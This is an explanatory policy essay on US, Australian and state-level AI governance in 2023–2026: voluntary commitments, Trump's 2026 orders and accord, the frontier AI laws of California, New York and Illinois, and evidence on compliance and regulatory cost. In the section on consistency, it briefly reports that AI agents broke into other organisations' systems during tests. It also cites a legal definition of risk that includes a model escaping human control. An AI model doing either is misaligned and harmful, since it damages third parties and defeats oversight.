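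Under the order, developers can choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. That limited release may come well before the public one. Press summaries often simplified this. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes previews before release to the public, and Gao writes that the White House required a 30-day review.

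Trump also specified that nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing them. Preclearance means government approval before a product is released. The clause prevents officials from finding such a power in that section, but the order expressly preserves their powers under other laws.

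In mid-June, according to Gao, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive that forced it to take two of its most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. At the end of the month, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved access case by case. Neither episode was preclearance under Order 14409, though the effect must have been hard for the companies to distinguish from it.

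Like Order 14179, Order 14409 does not use the word "guardrail". It places lighter legal demands on AI developers than Biden's order, which made reporting compulsory. But it allows closer inspection, because participating developers hand over the model itself before release, while Biden's order asked for information about it.

### An unpublished framework

Agencies finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, but the White House did not publish it. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is not. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

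More than ten companies discussed the framework with officials at the White House on August 4. Some attendees were still debating whether they needed another meeting, so it was unclear how final the text was. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework did not cover open models, whose weights anyone can download. The exemption spares the developers who could least afford a review, but it is harder to justify on security grounds because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

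Because the framework is secret, the four questions from the CHIPS rule cannot be answered in full. A developer outside the meetings could not know what level of hacking ability would bring its model under review, or what reviewers would look for. Five Democratic senators asked the White House to explain its criteria and the basis for the restrictions on Anthropic, and called for clear rules instead of shifting, improvised instructions. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition from left and right wanted the text published, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Vance had warned in Paris about safety rules that favour incumbents, yet his own administration had shown its rules to almost nobody except incumbents. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for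 testing AI models remains hidden*.

### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump added a second voluntary measure, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. Four of the six had also made Biden's commitments in July 2023. In an order signed the same day as the accord, Trump told the government to use "super intelligence", the term in the accord's name, instead of "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) summarises the order.

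Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The accord sets out four layers of checks on each company, including outside reviews and independent board-level supervision, and mentions possible future "laws or regulations". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, sitting beside Trump, said, "Trust and innovation are not in conflict. Safety is how trust is earned." Schumer had made much the same argument for guardrails three years earlier.

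Enforcement has since become a little firmer. In October Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On December 3 its chairs and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, still describes the accord as nonbinding. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, and the deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to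 ‘monitor model safety’*).

The auditors would fill a gap in the 2023 commitments, which left nobody to check whether companies kept their word. But the companies will hire the auditors themselves, and the accord sets no penalty for ignoring them.

### A new course or a new threat

Some reporters saw the events of 2026 as a reversal. Cameron's (2026) article on Order 14409 is titled *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, and Gao describes a marked turn away from deregulation. The administration was now asking to examine the models, after earlier cancelling a requirement to report test results.

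The administration presented its policy as consistent. According to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), Vance used the signing of the accord to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The texts mostly fit that description. Order 14409 repeats the case against burdensome regulation, disclaims any licensing requirement and measures only cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. The threat had also changed. Shortly before the August meeting, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Someone could consistently oppose broad rules in 2025 and support a narrow security check in 2026.

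The government's conduct in June is harder to reconcile with the Paris speech, in which Vance warned about officials holding back a young technology. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the arrangement a "soft compliance" system, which is nominally voluntary but which a company cannot refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk. If Ji is right, the policy changed more than the texts did. By the end of June, officials were deciding, customer by customer, who could use OpenAI's newest models.

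## Where the two views part: legal force, compliance and the cost of rules

The Biden and Trump administrations both obtained promises from AI companies without attaching a penalty for breaking them. Critics objected as soon as the July 2023 commitments came out. Caitriona Fitzgerald, deputy director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, said voluntary commitments were "not enough when it comes to Big Tech". In EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), she asked Congress and regulators for "meaningful, enforceable guardrails". She had to specify "meaningful" and "enforceable" because headlines already used the word "guardrails" for the companies' promises.

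Common Dreams (2023), a progressive news site, attributed Fitzgerald's phrase to "advocacy groups and experts", but the people it quoted had different views. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology also wanted "enforceable accountability measures". The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord called the commitments a "modest, but necessary, step". Rob Reich of Stanford called them "a big step forward" and, in the remarks quoted, did not ask for a law.

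Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, thought the voluntary commitments had to lead to binding regulation. His sharpest criticism, in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), was of the commitment on model weights. The White House said companies would release weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered". Scharre called this a "gaping hole" because anyone can strip the safeguards from a model once its weights are public. An uncensored variant of Meta's Llama 2 had appeared online a day after the model's release. Making the commitment legally binding would not have prevented such releases, because a company that considers the security risks and then releases weights on purpose has complied with it.

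The best argument for voluntary terms is that they can be changed quickly. The promises companies made in July 2023 covered only models more powerful than any in the industry. When eight more companies signed that September, the White House changed the scope to cover any model more powerful than the signing company's own best, which closed part of a loophole in two months. New York, by contrast, passed its AI safety law in 2025, rewrote it in 2026 and will start applying it in 2027.

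Voluntary terms also let companies try different methods and apply the same method in countries with different laws. But such terms work best when there are few companies to persuade. Tim Fist, also at CNAS, noted that the first seven signatories included most of the firms able to build frontier models. He thought it would be "near impossible" to secure promises from all the relevant makers of narrower AI systems, which far more companies can build.

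### Australia's ten guardrails

Australia made "guardrail" a regulatory category. In September 2024 its government published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard consisting of ten guardrails. The first nine asked organisations to:

- assign responsibility for AI
- manage its risks
- protect systems and govern data
- test and monitor systems
- keep people in control
- tell users when they are dealing with AI
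- let affected people challenge outcomes
- share information with others in the supply chain
- keep records.

The tenth was to consult the people a system affects.

That month the government also proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk settings, which would have applied both to developers and to organisations using AI. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises their focus as testing, transparency and accountability. The first nine largely matched the voluntary list. The tenth replaced consultation with a conformity assessment, a formal check that the organisation had met the other nine. This change addressed "Who checks?", the question from the CHIPS rule's four that voluntary texts most often leave unanswered.

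The government dropped its proposal for mandatory guardrails in its National AI Plan of December 2, 2025. IAPP reported that Australia would instead "continue to build on" its existing legal system, while a new AI Safety Institute would monitor and test the technology. A briefing by the law firm MinterEllison, *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, confirms that there will be no standalone AI Act. The plan concentrated on attracting investment in data centres, according to Reuters' *Australia rolls out AI roadmap, steps back from tougher rules* (2025). In *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, the legal academics Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called the decision a "major reversal".

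No company was released from a legal duty, because the mandatory guardrails had never become law. Australia's binding privacy and consumer protection laws also apply to AI, so the government could argue that it had chosen existing laws over new ones rather than left AI unregulated. But those laws were not written for AI, and they lack the general duty that the proposal would have added, to test a high-risk system and certify the result before anyone is harmed.

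### The laws of California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have moved towards binding rules. *California SB 53* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act both take effect on January 1, 2027, although Illinois delays its main duties for a year. All three cover developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in Biden's executive order. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million.

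New York's law, as set out in a New York State Senate bill (2026), for example, requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must explain how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what it does then, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 72 hours. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

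Under the law, each company sets its own danger thresholds, and the attorney general can seek a fine if the company fails to follow its own framework. The company's promise becomes binding, but the company still writes most of it. It can also change the framework later, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The legislature justified the law in the bill's findings by saying that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them gave information that was "consistent and sufficient".

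The law is narrower than what Fitzgerald wanted. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an AI without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. This definition does not cover fairness, privacy and civil rights, the subjects of EPIC's statement. The main penalty clause applies only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must report incidents, but that clause sets no fine for failing to report them.

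Illinois adds an annual independent audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as a significant step beyond the other two states. The details are in the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a late version but not the final one. The developer hires and pays the auditor, as under Trump's September accord, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, the fee cannot depend on the result, and the auditor must see the unredacted documents. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and can be fined for skipping the audit.

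| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
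| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |

California's legislators weakened their bill before passing it. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, limited some categories of reportable incident to those that caused actual harm, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Supporters of voluntary terms can fairly point out that a rule that binds everyone attracts more bargaining than a promise does, and may require less as a result.

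New York is preparing to enforce its law. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported that the state's registration portal for large developers opened on November 10, 2026. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Lawyers disagree about the combined effect of the three laws. Levi and colleagues describe an "emerging patchwork", which is the complaint behind Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) instead describes a "de facto national compliance standard", because the laws are similar and developers will offer the same models across the country. The second description fits frontier developers better. Despite the differences shown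 in the table, a company that met the strictest deadline and commissioned the audit would satisfy most of what all three states require.

Congress could still override the states. A bipartisan House draft would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. None of the three state laws requires approval before release, so the Senate draft would be stricter in this respect.

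### Whether companies kept their promises

Fitzgerald's objection would matter less if companies kept their voluntary promises anyway. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the 16 companies that eventually signed the 2023 commitments had kept them. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by December 31, 2024 showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers scored every case separately, and the whole team settled disagreements.

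OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13 percent. The average was 53 percent. The seven original signatories averaged 69 percent and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 percent, though both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence.

The weakest area was the security of model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17 percent in their abstract and 23 percent in their results. The averages differ because the paper lists Palantir among the companies that scored zero but gives it full marks in the table of scores. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero.

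The highest average, 92 percent, was for labelling AI-generated audio and images. Many companies got those points by default because they made no models that produce audio or images. The eight that did averaged 84 percent. Testing averaged 35 percent, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every category of risk named in the commitments.

These scores measure disclosure, which may differ from conduct. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company could honour the other seven in private and score zero on them. This matters most for weight security, where a company has good reason not to describe its defences. But some companies published enough to earn points for each of the security indicators, so secrecy does not fully explain the zeros.

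The method can also be too generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The study also cannot show that the promises changed anyone's behaviour. For example, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they had strong commercial reasons to do so regardless of the promises.

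The researchers' two scorers initially differed on about a quarter of the 480 cases, partly because the commitments were so vague. If two people reading the same documents cannot agree on whether a company has kept a promise, the Federal Trade Commission would struggle to prove that the company had broken it. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments and regular public reports on how companies have met them. The state laws require some of that reporting and prohibit materially false statements about it.

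### What rules cost

Vance argued in Paris that regulation deters new products and burdens small firms, citing the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as an example. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tried to measure that effect by tracking 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. When the law took effect in May 2018, more than a third of available apps disappeared, and the rate of new app releases fell by 47 percent.

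The economists explain the fall in new apps with a simple model. A developer launches an app if its expected revenue is higher than the development cost, C₀. The GDPR raises that cost to C₁ and reduces revenue by an amount Δ, for example by making targeted advertising harder. The developer will now launch only if the revenue expected before the law is higher than C₁ + Δ. Since nobody can reliably predict which apps will succeed, the abandoned ones include future hits as well as failures. Consistent with this, the number of new apps that quickly reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as much as the number of new apps overall. Janßen and colleagues also used a model of supply and demand to estimate that the long-run benefit to users would fall by 32 percent, before counting any benefit from better privacy.

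University of Oxford researchers, in a 2022 response, dispute that the GDPR caused the loss of apps. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would begin removing outdated apps, and it was also improving its detection of copies and other poor-quality apps. The Play Store lost more than 116,000 apps on a single day in late March 2018, about eight weeks before the GDPR took effect. Apple's App Store, which the law also covered, had no comparable collapse. It lost about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law took effect, but it had already lost 8 percent beforehand.

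The original study also lacks a control group. Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that apps unaffected by the GDPR are hard to find, because it applies to any firm that handles EU residents' data, wherever the firm is based. They considered changes in Google's policies but concluded that the timing did not fit. According to the Oxford response, they overlooked the clean-up in reaching that conclusion.

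The objection is strongest against the figure for disappearing apps, since Google itself was deleting them. It is weaker against the fall in new apps, although stricter review may have kept some of those out too. There is also direct evidence that the law reduced the supply of apps, from a survey of 650 German app developers by Janßen and colleagues. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The GDPR probably prevented some useful products, but the study does not establish that it eliminated a third of the market.

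Even a reliable estimate for the GDPR would be a poor guide to the state AI laws. The GDPR applies to a one-person app business as well as to Google, and it affects how apps earn money from advertising. The state laws apply only above a level of computing power that almost no start-up can afford, their most expensive duties start at $500 million in revenue, and they don't affect how developers make money. A company with $1 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $40 million under the GDPR, but no more than $1 million for a first violation of New York's main requirements. The smaller fine makes New York's law less likely to put a company out of business, but also less likely to make it comply.

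Rules can also delay the release of frontier models. A start-up that builds its product on another company's model has no duties under New York's framework rules, but it must wait if the developer postpones a release to finish its risk assessment. The GDPR study, which counted new apps after a privacy law, cannot show how long that wait would be or whether the assessment would be worth it.

There is little direct evidence on the effects of AI rules because the rules are so new. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was little evidence for comparing voluntary and mandatory approaches. California's law has been in force for less than a year, and the other two have not taken effect. OpenAI and Anthropic continued to release frontier models in 2026, so California's law did not halt development, but nobody can know what they would have released without it. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026),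 John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a policy judgement and doesn't measure the laws' effects, but it shows that support for such laws extends beyond the groups that criticised the 2023 promises.

The record on California's bill only partly supports Vance's suspicion that incumbents want regulation to keep out competitors. Anthropic supported the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. But two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology association TechNet opposed it unless it was amended. The revenue threshold also puts the heaviest costs on companies like Anthropic and spares smaller rivals. Those costs would weigh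 more on a challenger whose revenue has just passed $500 million than on a much larger firm, so the law could still favour the largest companies it covers. The exemption for smaller companies may not last. The California Legislature wrote in its findings that their models could one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".
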